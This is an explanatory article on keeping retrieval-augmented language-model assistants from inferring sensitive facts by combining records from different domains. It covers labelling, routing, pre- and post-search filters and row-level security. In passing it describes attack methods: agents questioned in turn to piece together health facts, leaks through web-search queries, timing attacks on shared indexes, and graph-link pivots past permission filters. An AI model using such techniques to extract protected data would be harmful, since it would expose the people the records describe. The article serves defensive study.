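# Domain-aware retrieval and context limits as defences against cross-domain inference in language models

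## How harmless documents combine into a disclosure

Domain-aware retrieval and context limits are two ways of controlling what a language model may read before it answers. Companies connect language models to their documents, to records of past conversations and to tools such as calendars and databases, and the model writes its answer from whatever it finds there. The information in these places falls into domains: bodies of information, such as health records, payroll or one client's files, each with its own rules about who may use it and for what. A model that can read several domains at once can work out things that none of them contains. Domain-aware retrieval selects material by its domain and permitted use as well as by its relevance to the question. A context limit caps or cuts what the model gets to read for a given task. (The term has nothing to do with the maximum length of text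 a model can take in.)

The worry is older than language models. Intelligence analysts call it the mosaic effect, and database researchers have long studied it as the inference problem. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026), a paper on what public text gives away about people and organisations, cites a 1951 case in which analysts set out to reproduce a classified order of battle (the list of a military's units and how they are organised) and recovered most of it from public sources alone. A language model can combine sources in the same way by accident, while answering an ordinary question.

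### How retrieval feeds the model

A common way to connect a model to documents is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under that name. Before anyone asks a question, the system extracts the text from the files and splits it into passages of perhaps a hundred words. An embedding model, which is a neural network, then turns each passage into a list of numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too, finds the passages with the closest vectors, and adds them to the prompt with the question. The language model then writes an answer. Its context is everything in the model's input at that moment, including instructions, the question, passages, memories and the results of tools.

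The scoring rule in its usual form comes from Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. For a question *q* and a passage *p*,

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p)$$

where $E_Q$ and $E_P$ are the networks that encode questions and passages. The score is a dot product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. From a collection *C* the retriever returns

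$$D_k(q) = \operatorname{top-}k_{\,p \in C}\ \mathrm{sim}(q,p)$$

that is, the *k* passages with the highest scores. Karpukhin and colleagues searched 21 million passages of Wikipedia this way and give 20 to 100 as typical values of *k*. Some systems add a similarity threshold, a minimum score that a passage must reach however few others there are.

Karpukhin and colleagues trained the encoders on questions paired with passages that answer them, so the score measures how much a passage is likely to help with a question. It does this well even when the two use different words. For example, the right passage for the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" contains the phrase "the villain Sauron". Similarly, a question about someone's absences can retrieve records that never use the word "absence".

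The model can also use a passage that only hints at the answer. Lewis and colleagues count this among the advantages of their design over earlier systems, which could only copy out a stretch of retrieved text. On a set of real questions from Google users, their system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer, where a copying system would have scored zero. Some of those answers probably came from what the model had memorised in training, so the figure overstates how much it pieced together from hints. This ability is useful in a system that answers trivia questions, but in one that searches personnel files it can reveal facts that the files only hint at.

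*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) points out that the language model plays no part in the search in this plain form of RAG. It works with the passages it gets. Newer systems give the search to an agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as a search engine, email or a database. An agent chooses what to look up and can use the results of one search to write the next query.

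### The clinic example

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can search three places.

| Domain | Who reads it, and why | What it holds about Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Leave records | Managers, to plan the week | Dana is off every Tuesday afternoon |
| Expense claims | Managers and finance staff, to approve and pay claims | Dana takes taxis to one particular address |
| Address directory | Everyone, to find places | Nothing; it lists that address as a cancer clinic |

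No record mentions an illness. Dana's manager asks the assistant why she keeps missing the Tuesday meeting. The leave record ranks high in the search results, and the search may well also return the taxi claims, which contain Dana's name and a run of Tuesday dates. A single search will probably miss the directory entry, which contains neither her name nor a day of the week and is connected to the question only by an address that appears in the claims. An agent that reads the claims and then looks up the address will find the entry, and can tell the manager that Dana is probably having treatment for cancer.

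The inference is only probable, since Dana may be driving home a parent who has treatment at the clinic, but a wrong guess by her manager could harm her as much as a right one. The claims and the directory are enough to place Dana at a cancer clinic. The leave record adds that the visits fill an afternoon every week, which fits a course of treatment better than an errand. Hiding only the leave records would therefore weaken the inference a little, while hiding the directory would prevent it unless the model already knew the address or could search the web.

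### Cross-domain inference, and two failures that resemble it

Cross-domain inference means deriving a sensitive fact from items in two or more domains when no single item states it. If the result reaches someone who is not entitled to it, that is disclosure by synthesis. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, puts the problem in terms of access control, under the name aggregation inference. A user has permission to read each of the resources $d_1, \dots, d_j$, and the system combines them:

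$$r = f(d_1, \dots, d_j)$$

Ordinary access control cannot determine whether the user also has permission to see *r*, because it checks each $d_i$ separately and *r* is not a stored item with permissions of its own. Tallam lists ways in which language models make the problem worse. The function *f* is a neural network with no formal specification. An agent discovers its sources as it goes, so nobody can list $d_1$ to $d_j$ in advance, and the person asking may never learn which sources went into the answer. Tallam regards the general problem as unsolved.

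This leaves open when *r* counts as something new. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) require that the conclusion be sensitive, that no single source support it, and that some combination of at least two sources do so. Evidence supports a conclusion if it makes the conclusion highly likely under a fixed rubric. The conclusion need not follow logically, so the definition suits the clinic case. The sources can all come from the same domain, so the conditions also cover inferences that separating domains would not prevent.

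Direct disclosure is a simpler failure: the answer repeats a sensitive fact that one source already states. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, define the verbatim case. With *S* the sensitive content in the store and *y* the model's answer, a leak has occurred if

$$\exists\, s \in S \ \text{ such that } \ s \subseteq y$$

This test would catch the leak if Dana's leave file contained a doctor's note naming her diagnosis and the assistant quoted it. It does not catch the answer in the clinic example, because the store holds no passage about Dana's illness for the answer to repeat. A defence can likewise stop one kind of leak and miss the other. A filter that hides the doctor's note from managers may work perfectly in an experiment on direct disclosure but do nothing about the taxi claims, which the manager is allowed to see. A rule against combining leave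 records with expense claims would not stop the assistant from quoting the note.

Cross-domain leakage is the inappropriate influence of information from one domain on an answer in another, whether or not the model infers anything. For example, Dana might tell the assistant that her treatment makes her tire easily and ask how to cope. If it mentions her tiredness a month later in an email it drafts to a client, it has leaked information that she gave it directly. A system can avoid such leaks by ignoring information irrelevant to the task, and an experiment can measure how well it does so. But a good score is weak evidence that the system prevents inference, because the records that expose Dana are all relevant to her manager's question. A bad score is also hard to interpret, because it can include leaks that disclose nothing to anyone else, such as letting Dana's health influence the restaurants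 the assistant suggests to her.

### Who learns the conclusion

Experiments on disclosure by synthesis also differ in their threat model, meaning their assumptions about who might learn the secret and what that person can see.

One is the user who may read each document but is not entitled to what they reveal together, like Dana's manager. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested a version of this in which the data is split among several agents. Each agent held a table that looks harmless alone, such as customer numbers with names, customer numbers with purchases, or insurance claims, and another agent questioned them in turn. In their illustration, the questioner learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, finds no heart condition in his insurance claims, and concludes that he is checking himself for an undiagnosed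 one. Against agents whose only protection was to reason step by step before answering, the questioner got the sensitive fact in more than 60% of cases. The experimenters had given it a correct plan of what to ask, and they describe the result as an approximate upper bound. A manager without a plan would presumably do worse against the same agents, but an assistant that reads all the tables itself can combine them for the manager.

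The recipient of something the assistant writes may also learn too much, even when the user is entitled to see all the information used, often because it is the user's own data. Qiao and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete clauses. It puts the obvious conclusion in the report, which goes to the employee's manager. Checking the user's permissions does not prevent this. In the clinic example, the same kind of disclosure would occur if Dana asked the assistant to tell her team that she will miss the Tuesday meetings and the assistant explained why.

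In the third threat model, an outsider sees only the searches that an agent sends to the web. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,001 research tasks that force an agent to alternate between private company files and public pages. In one task, the agent searches twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a retailer called Lee's Market, finds the figure of 15% in a private file, and then uses that figure in another search. An observer who sees these searches can guess that 15% was the growth rate. The paper grades the observer on guessing what the agent is researching, answering set questions about the private files, and stating true facts about them unprompted, which is the hardest. When the agent was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of attempts. After the model was trained only to solve the tasks,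 the rate rose to 51.8%, in part because the model sent more searches.

Those percentages come from a deliberately harsh test. The observer sees every search from one task, in order and with no other traffic, and Gurung and colleagues say that a partial view might give different rates. The headline figure also counts private facts that a single search reveals, so it includes direct disclosure as well as disclosure by combination.

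### What relevance leaves out

In the clinic example, every reader had permission for every record, yet something plainly went wrong. The theory of contextual integrity offers an explanation. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, proposed it in a law review article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), which ties privacy to the norms of particular settings rather than to secrecy. A flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a patient's symptoms should flow to the doctor, but not from the doctor to the patient's employer.

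Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes such a norm by five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it is sent (such as in confidence or with consent). Dana's taxi claim is travel information about Dana, sent by Dana to the people who handle expenses, on the understanding that they will use it to pay her back. The inference changes the type of information, so the manager receives health information that Dana never sent.

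Companies that analyse personal data commonly assume that if they rightfully hold some data, they may also hold whatever they can derive from it. Nissenbaum rejects this, arguing that a prediction of heart disease is still subject to the norms that govern medical facts, even if it was derived from body weight and habits. Nissenbaum also argues that what a seemingly harmless piece of data reveals may be a reason to restrict that data itself. Applied strictly, this would be very hard to put into practice, since almost any record reveals something when combined with the right other record. A company that restricted its address directory to protect Dana would have to restrict a great deal else.

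The formula for retrieval takes in only the text of the question and the text of the passage, which is much less than the five parameters cover. If Dana's manager and the company nurse type the same words, they get the same vector and the same passages. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in companies, observes that many RAG systems start out this way, as relevance engines, and argues that retrieval must also depend on the user's identity and role, the classification of the data and the business purpose. Purpose matters most in the clinic example, because the manager would pass an identity check for each record. Nissenbaum's five parameters do not include purpose, though the 2019 article expresses growing sympathy for adding use as another parameter.

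*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI systems and defines compositional privacy harm. A chain of steps causes this harm when each step is lawful in itself, removing any one of them would have prevented the harm, and the outcome breaks the norms of the setting where the information began, or a legal rule protecting it, with a real effect on the person. In the paper's example, X has survived cancer and lives in a country where the law lets survivors keep an old diagnosis from insurers. X talks to a chatbot about the fear of relapse and later asks it for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot never uses the word "cancer" in its draft, but it mentions regular hospital follow-ups and a career break for health reasons. The insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, reads the form and rates X as a higher risk.

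KC and colleagues observe that no hint about health would have entered the form if the chatbot had been able to reach only the notes that X had made in similar settings, which is effectively domain-aware retrieval. They conclude that a memory which retrieves by relevance alone inherently risks reusing information where it does not belong. A system that respected contextual integrity would have to store the setting in which it received each piece of information, judge whether a later use suits that setting, and block transfers that have no separate justification.

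This is a legal argument framed around European law, with no experiments, so it doesn't show how often such chains occur. KC and colleagues consider the objection that the chatbot may already have broken the EU data protection rule against reusing data for an incompatible purpose, which would mean that not every step was lawful. They answer that the chatbot's declared purpose, "personalised assistance", covers the reuse. That seems right as long as regulators accept purposes that broad. The example also combines two failures. Information X shared in confidence leaks into the questionnaire, which is cross-domain leakage, and the insurer's software then draws an inference from the traces. Stopping the leak would have protected X, but that doesn't tell us much about how to protect Dana, who confided in nobody.

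### Where a restriction can act

The most direct restriction leaves the scoring formula alone and shrinks the collection it runs over. Write $C(u,t)$ for the passages that user *u* may draw on for task *t*. The retriever then returns

$$D_k(q,u,t) = \operatorname{top-}k_{\,p \in C(u,t)}\ \mathrm{sim}(q,p)$$

and a passage outside $C(u,t)$ stays out of the context however well it matches. For this to work, somebody or something must have labelled the passages by domain when they went into the store, and must also decide which domains the question calls for. Memories of past conversations need the same treatment, for instance by keeping each domain's memories in a separate store.

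After the search and before the model reads anything, the system can also drop passages below a similarity threshold, lower *k*, or strip out details the task does not need. If the expense claims reach the model with dates and amounts but without addresses, the model can still total Dana's taxi fares but has no addresses to look up in the directory.

An agent chooses its own searches, so the restriction has to apply to its tools. This is practical because, as Weber explains, a language model can only produce text. It writes a request for a tool, and the surrounding software carries it out. That software can also refuse requests. For example, it could let an agent open the expense claims or the directory in one task, but never both, even if the agent asks for both.

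None of this stops a manager who asks about leave on Monday and about taxis on Wednesday. A system can detect this only if it records what it has told each person, and even then the manager may look up the address without the assistant's help. Tallam calls for both a check at every retrieval and limits on combinations that apply before the system returns a result.

Whose permissions these checks should use depends on the threat model. When Dana asks for a message to her team, *u* in the formula has to stand for the team, not Dana. When an agent searches the web, the query itself is disclosed, so the restriction has to apply before the agent writes it. An agent that has never had Dana's records in its context cannot put them into a query. All of these checks can also block legitimate work, because a benefits officer arranging Dana's sick pay at her request may need exactly the combination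 of information that her manager must not have.

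## Deciding which domain a document or question belongs to

A system that restricts its search by domain relies on labels stored with the passages. It uses the user's role, a declared purpose or the wording of the question to determine which domains it may search. A wrong label or a wrong choice of domains changes which passages the model receives.

### Where a document's label comes from

The easiest way to label a document is by its source. A file from the payroll system can be labelled as payroll, and its folder or owner may already determine who can open it. Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service for companies' own applications, can copy a document's permissions and sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", from the file store SharePoint and check them whenever someone searches.

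If nobody labelled the documents at the source, a company can draw up a fixed list of categories and have a classifier apply it. The list can be short; one taxonomy for an assistant's memories, for example, has eleven domains. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), a model chose the right category 95.0% of the time. It runs on an ordinary Apple computer, so confidential files need not leave the company.

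Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, which tested classifiers on US diplomatic cables from WikiLeaks. Officials had marked the cables as restricted or unrestricted when they wrote them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies got 99% of the raw cables right, largely by picking up leftover markings such as "(C)" for confidential at the start of a paragraph. On a sample of 16,000 cables without the markings, it got 86% right. The best model got 89% right and missed about 13% of the restricted cables. The lower figures are more useful for planning, because there is little need for a classifier when a document still carries its marking.

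A model can also propose categories itself. The labelling prompt in *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (2026) supplies a hierarchy of categories, allows several labels per document and includes an instruction to create a new label when none fits. The model can then label unforeseen kinds of documents, but no access rule will yet cover a category it has just created.

These labels describe what a document contains. Models are less reliable at labelling who may read it. In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) wrote labels by hand for 105 synthetic documents from a clinic. Each label gave a sensitivity tier, such as "clinical" or "financial", and listed the roles allowed to read the document. A simple program then used the labels to decide whether each of 24 people could have each document, for a total of 2,520 decisions. When language models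 wrote the labels instead, they matched the hand-written tier on 78–86% of documents but the hand-written list of roles on only 23–80%. Depending on the model, the program released 9 to 64 documents that it should have withheld and withheld 26 to 100 that it should have released.

Thornton and colleagues also had each model label the same documents five times with an identical prompt. Between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed between runs. A majority vote across the five runs didn't reliably help, and for one model (Sonnet 5) it led to more wrongful releases than any single run. Because one person wrote the reference labels, some of the disagreement about roles may reflect a defensible alternative policy, but that can't explain why a model's labels changed between runs. A more capable model might guess the policy better, but a patient's chart doesn't show which nurses the clinic wants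 to have access. Thornton and colleagues suggest having a model draft the description and an accountable person approve the list of readers, though they haven't tested this.

### Giving a question its domain

The system can decide what a question may draw on without reading the question. In Thornton and colleagues' design, the program checks the user's role, the capacity in which the user is acting and the people the user is responsible for. A doctor acting in an administrative capacity gets no patient records, and a doctor who isn't assigned to a patient can't get that patient's records. Rephrasing the question therefore can't widen access. A declared purpose could work similarly if the system took it from the software in use, for example by treating anything typed into the payroll program as a payroll question.

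The alternative is a router, a classifier that predicts from a question's wording which collections hold the answer. Pellet, Perez and Puren (2026), in *ORDER*, trained one on questions about France in 1887, each of which needed two of three sources (two newspapers and the records of parliament). It picked the right pair 80.1% of the time. Nearly all its errors confused one newspaper with the other, so Pellet and colleagues always search both and use the router only to decide whether to add the parliamentary records. It got that decision right 98.9% of the time, omitting the records for 2 of the 287 questions that needed them and adding them for 3 of the 151 that didn't. Merging domains that a router confuses is a good way to raise its accuracy, but it removes the barrier between them, so it only suits domains that can safely mix.

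Routers also do well when the sources are few and clearly different. In *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026), a small model trained to choose between a company's databases and its slide decks chose correctly for 528 of 563 synthetic questions (93.8%), about 35 percentage points better than the same model without the training.

Accuracy falls when there are many overlapping sources. Sudarshan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Routing End User Queries to Enterprise Databases*, tested collections of 80 and 206 databases. A language model that reranked a shortlist of five put the right database first 71% of the time in the smaller collection and 68% in the larger. A more structured method raised the figure for the larger collection to 79%. When a simpler router based on embeddings chose the wrong database, it usually chose one about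 the same subject as the right one (75% of errors in the smaller collection and 86% in the larger). These errors do little harm if a company only wants to keep health data apart from finance data, but they are especially serious for a law firm with one database per client.

Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, studied an office assistant that passes requests to up to 110 specialised agents with 584 tools between them. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of chosen tools that were suitable with the share of suitable tools that were chosen. With GPT-5.4 as the router, F1 fell from 58% to 42% as the catalogue grew from 51 tools to 584, and it was 28% on real users' requests with the full catalogue. The most common error, at 19% of choices, was sending a specific request to a general-purpose agent. This error is worrying for privacy because a general search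 agent is likely to have the widest access. Using embeddings to shortlist 20 tools before the router chose reduced it to 4%.

All these studies measure whether the router finds the right source, but not what an unauthorised reader learns. This gap is common. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and found that only 21 used a main measurement of whether protected content reached a user or an attacker could reconstruct it.

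Even a perfect router would not stop a user from rephrasing a question. If the assistant refuses to discuss Dana's health, her manager can ask which address she takes taxis to on Tuesdays. That really is a question about expenses, and a good router will send it to the expense claims. It is therefore safer to let the router narrow what the user's permissions allow but never extend it:

$$C(u,t) \cap R(q)$$

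Here $C(u,t)$ is, as before, what user *u* may draw on for task *t*, and $R(q)$ is what the router selects for question *q*. This does little to protect Dana, because her manager may read all three sources. Unless the rules for $C(u,t)$ consider purpose, the only remaining restriction is $R(q)$, which the manager can influence through the wording of the question.

### A filter for confidential questions

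Byun, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise*, built a filter that makes a related decision about whether a question is safe to send to a language model outside the company. Their system serves engineers in the Korean car industry. If the filter classifies a question as safe, an outside model writes background material for the answer. Otherwise, the system relies on internal documents and reports that an expert prepared in advance. The filter is a small language model (Qwen2.5-3B) trained on 2,340 questions that engineers wrote with help from Claude, another language model.

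The filter caught 99.01% of the confidential questions that named a vehicle project. Its recall, the share of confidential questions it caught, was 74.35% on the full test set, which contains 101 confidential questions with project names and 90 without. These percentages imply that it caught 142 of the 191, including 100 with names and 42 without, so its recall on questions without names was about 47%. The 74.35% figure is sometimes mistaken for that recall.

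One of the harder questions is why a bracket in a door has to move and what is wrong with its current position. It is confidential because it reveals a weakness in the design, though nothing in the wording marks it as secret. An engineer who leaves out the project name as a precaution makes the question more likely to get past the filter. A human expert did about as well as the filter on the full set, with a recall of 76.44%, so much of the difficulty probably lies in the questions themselves.

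The filter wrongly flagged only 3 of 103 safe questions in this test. But when Byun and colleagues ran the whole system on 135 requests for technical reports, it classified 101 as confidential, and those got no newly written outside material. The paper doesn't report how many of the 101 really were confidential.

### When a question fits two domains or none

A system also needs a rule for documents without a label and questions without a clear domain. It can fail open and search anyway, or fail closed and withhold whatever it can't positively permit. In their classic guide to computer security, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder recommend failing closed, so that access depends on a reason to permit it rather than the absence of a reason to refuse. Thornton and colleagues' program follows this rule, as does Azure AI Search, which according to Microsoft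 returns an error rather than partly filtered results if it can't check permissions.

Designers who care mainly about good answers tend to prefer failing open, which means searching more widely when the right domain is unclear. The router in *VDGR-RAG* (2026) gives each knowledge base a confidence score and searches all but the low-scoring ones, which suits a question that spans two fields. *RealRoute* (2026) can search one source or, when the routing is uncertain, take a capped amount of evidence from several. A deployed job-search system in *A Unified Structured Query Understanding Framework for Industrial Semantic Search* (2026) sends unclear requests to a broad keyword search. If the sources were leave records, expense claims and a directory, this approach would put all three into the context whenever the question was vague.

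A system can unintentionally fail open, letting through documents it should block. Suppose a filter keeps out health records by requiring that the domain is "not equal" to health. In an ordinary database query, this condition also matches items with no domain field, according to MongoDB's documentation, so every unlabelled document gets through. The database ChromaDB instead leaves those items out, according to Mastra, which makes tools for building agents. A filter that lists the permitted domains avoids the problem. Software errors can have the same effect even when the labels are right. In early 2026, Underhill reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (2026) that Microsoft's office assistant had summarised emails labelled confidential despite rules against it. Microsoft attributed this to a code error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders, in a notice quoted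 in Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

Failing closed also blocks some legitimate requests. With labels from GPT-5.4, Thornton and colleagues' program wrongly released only 9 documents, the fewest with any model's labels, but refused 100 of the 259 legitimate requests.

The assistant can instead ask the user what they mean. Larooij (2026), in *Sensitivity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Intent Clarification*, warns that if the assistant searches a private collection to write its question, the question can reveal private information. For example, asking Dana's manager "Do you mean her medical leave?" reveals that Dana has medical leave.

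### How labels go wrong

Some documents belong to more than one domain. Thornton and colleagues attach one label to a whole document, so a record with both a diagnosis and a billing code has to go in a single tier. The models' tier errors were concentrated in such records. Labelling each passage separately would be more precise but takes more work, and a single passage can still mix domains.

Summaries raise a similar problem because they combine material from several sources. According to Microsoft, when Microsoft 365 Copilot writes a document from several labelled files, the result inherits the label with the highest priority, so a "Confidential" file and a "Highly Confidential" one produce a "Highly Confidential" document. This works because the labels are ranked. Payroll and health have no such ranking, so a summary that draws on both should keep both labels, and only someone entitled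 to both should be able to read it. Even that would not protect Dana, because a summary of her leave, her taxis and the directory would inherit no health label. None of those sources has one, and her manager is entitled to all three.

Many systems don't track sources this carefully. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, notes that systems lose information about sources when they condense stored passages, and that traces of a deleted document remain in summaries.

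Labels can also miss the part of a record that matters. Microsoft warns that a label on a shared site or team doesn't apply to the items inside it, and that a label on a meeting invitation covers the text but not the date or the recipients. The missing date matters because a model can make an inference like the one about Dana from dates alone.

Finally, labels go out of date. According to Microsoft, Azure AI Search doesn't pick up a changed label until it next indexes the documents. Microsoft (2026) describes a SharePoint search design in which someone who has lost access to a file may still see its contents until the next update. Removing outdated material works better than telling the model to ignore it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), agents acted unsafely on withdrawn records 43.1% of the time. An instruction to disregard those records only lowered this to 37.2%, because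 nothing in the context showed which records were out of date. Filtering them out of the store reduced unsafe actions to 0 of 1,620 cases.

### What a 5% error rate does to a three-part inference

Suppose a labeller is right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and an inference needs three items. The chance that at least one of the three has the wrong label is

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14.3\%$$

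Whether a labelling error exposes anything depends on its direction and on the rule that uses the labels. Suppose first that every error labels an item as coming from a harmless domain that anyone may read.

| Rule | What opens the inference | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold all three items | All three labels are wrong | 0.01% |
| Withhold one item and allow the other two | The label on the withheld item is wrong | 5% |
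| Allow each item alone but block the three together | Any of the three labels is wrong | 14.3% |

The last rule is the most fragile because it detects the dangerous combination only if the system recognises all three items. It is also the most permissive, so a company that chooses it to keep useful answers needs better labels than one that withholds more.

If every error puts an item in a domain that the person asking cannot access, the inference stays blocked, but a benefits officer who legitimately needs all three items will be denied at least one of them 14.3% of the time.

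Repetition makes exposure more likely. If the system withholds Dana's expense claims and she has filed twelve for the same taxi ride, a single mislabelled claim is enough to reveal the address. If labelling errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or about 46%. In practice, claims on the same form tend to get the same label, so the chance of a leak would be closer to 5%, but a leak would expose all twelve claims together. An attacker who could corrupt labels could cause a leak deliberately.

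A figure of 95% is also optimistic for some labels. The best model in Thornton and colleagues' experiment matched the list of permitted roles on 80% of documents. At that rate, the chance of at least one wrong list among three documents would be about 49%. A wrong list doesn't always change who gets a document, since the mistake may concern a role that nobody asking holds.

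## Filtering documents before the model reads them

Once passages have labels, a system can use them to keep some passages out of the search, so that the model never reads them.

### How a filter works

Suppose Dana's manager opens the company's scheduling program and asks its assistant why Dana misses the Tuesday meeting. The program gets the manager's identity from the login and can take the purpose, scheduling, from its own function. It then looks up what this manager may read and what scheduling requires, and uses the result to set a condition on the labels, such as "the domain is leave and the employee is on this manager's team". The database ranks only the passages that meet this condition, and the language model receives the highest-ranked ones with the question. Because the model doesn't set the condition, the manager can't widen the search by prompting it.

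This gives the set $C(u,t)$, the passages that user *u* may draw on for task *t*, two parts:

$$C(u,t) = \{\, p \in C : u \in \mathrm{readers}(p) \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{domain}(p) \in \mathrm{needed}(t) \,\}$$

A system can filter documents by who may read them (a permission filter) without filtering them by domain (a purpose filter), or the reverse.

*HONEYBEE* (2025), a paper on access control for vector databases, explains that companies usually give permissions to roles, such as "nurse" or "payroll clerk", and then give roles to people. To decide whether a person may see a given row, the database looks up the person's roles and what those roles permit. Companies rarely list each document's readers by name, because such lists are hard to keep up to date.

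The filter can be a few lines in a database query. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) gives an example that selects the documents of one tenant, meaning a customer or team whose data must be kept separate from that of others on the same system. The query also requires that the documents are recent, fall in the requested categories and list the user as a permitted reader. It returns the five closest to the question.

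A fixed rule like this can outperform an AI-based filter. Liu and colleagues cite a test of ARBITER, which uses AI to filter by role. Over 389 queries, ARBITER reached an F1 score of 0.89, while a simple static filter reached 0.93 to 0.94.

### Before the search, after it, or in separate indexes

A system can filter out passages the user may not see before it ranks the rest, or it can rank all passages and then remove the forbidden ones. It can also keep a separate index for each domain and search only the permitted ones. These options differ in security, cost and recall (the share of relevant, permitted passages that the search finds).

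| Design | Security | Recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before the search | Forbidden passages stay in the database, though response times can give hints about them | Complete if the search is exact | One index, with a condition on every query |
| Filter after the search | Other software handles forbidden passages before deleting them | Poor for users who may read only a small share of the store | One index, with extra passages to fetch and discard |
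| Separate index per domain | A forgotten condition can't mix domains, but opening the wrong index exposes all of it | Complete within a domain if the search is exact; wider questions need several searches | More indexes to run, and copies of any document that belongs in several |

Filtering late can greatly reduce recall. Suppose a user is allowed to read one document in ten, permission is unrelated to relevance, and the search fetches ten passages. On average, one passes the filter. The chance that none passes is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, even if the store holds plenty of relevant passages that the user is allowed to read. Fetching 100 passages would raise the average to ten, but the system would also have to handle about 90 that the user is not allowed to see.

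Filtering first avoids this problem if the database compares the question with every permitted passage. But large collections usually rely on an approximate index, which links each vector to its neighbours and follows those links towards the question. Some databases search the index first and apply the filter only to the results, so a query that appears to filter first can still return too few passages.

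Budigi and Sirigiri compared the speed of the two approaches on 50,000 documents, but not their recall. With a date filter, the median search took 9.63 milliseconds when the software looked up the dates in a separate step and 0.75 milliseconds when it used a single query. They simulated the slower design with two tables in one database, so the gap may differ with separate products.

Liu and colleagues conclude from their survey that late checks are a much greater security risk than early ones. Their main evidence comes from Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026), where fetching first and checking afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. The model did not necessarily read that text, since a late filter can still delete it before the model reads it. But until then, other software has access to the text and might log it, summarise it or pass it to another agent.

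A database that returns only permitted rows can still leak information about other rows if everyone's data shares an index. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) studies this leakage in the PostgreSQL database and two text search engines. Earlier work showed that response times could reveal whether a hidden value was present, and that the word statistics used to rank search results could reveal whether a keyword appeared in private documents. The paper extends the timing attack on PostgreSQL well beyond testing whether a value is present. These attacks require choosing queries and observing the results closely, which is probably harder through an assistant that writes its own queries than with direct access to the database.

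Separate indexes remove most of this risk. According to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in systems that connect models to tools, Amazon recommends that systems with several tenants use either separate indexes or filters that confine each search to one tenant's section. Administrators often prefer a shared index because one database is easier to run than many. Separate indexes suit a law firm that never needs to search two clients' files together, but they work less well in an ordinary office, where permissions differ from person to person and many documents are shared across departments.

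### Row-level security

If a programmer forgets to include a permission filter, a search can return documents the user isn't allowed to see. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) found that searches without a permission check retrieved another tenant's data in 98–100% of probes. They propose checking permissions on the server that runs an agent's searches, where the agent can't skip the check.

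Row-level security puts the check in the database. An administrator attaches a rule to a table, such as "users see only their own tenant's rows", and the database applies it to every query, whoever wrote the query. In their survey, Liu and colleagues credit this method with reducing leakage between tenants from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The figures come from Budigi and Sirigiri, who divided 50,000 documents among 20 tenants. They compared a design in which the application filtered the results, with simulated bugs in its filter, with one in which the database filtered within the query.

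A rate of 0.2% is two leaks in 1,000 queries. It depends on how many bugs the simulation contained, so it is weak evidence of how often real systems leak. If both designs leaked equally often, two leaks would both come from the first design one time in four, so the difference between the designs is too small to count as statistical evidence. A better reason to put the rule inside the database is that a query can't omit it.

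However, that argument doesn't quite fit the query that Budigi and Sirigiri print. The query names the tenant in an ordinary search condition, which the application has to supply each time. A programmer could leave that condition out, although Budigi and Sirigiri write that nobody can forget the filter in their design. Their claim would hold if an administrator had attached the filter to the table.

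### When a search follows links past the filter

Some systems combine the ordinary search with a knowledge graph. They extract names, such as those of people, products and suppliers, from every passage and link each passage to the names it mentions. After the ordinary search finds some passages, the system follows these links to other passages that mention the same names. This helps with questions that no single document answers.

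A retrieval system can bypass its own filter by following links between documents, as Scott Thornton (2026) shows in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*. In one example, an engineer asks what a login service depends on. The ordinary search returns only permitted engineering documents, but the system then follows links through a shared supplier to another tenant's confidential incident reports. It checks permissions during the ordinary search but not when it follows the links.

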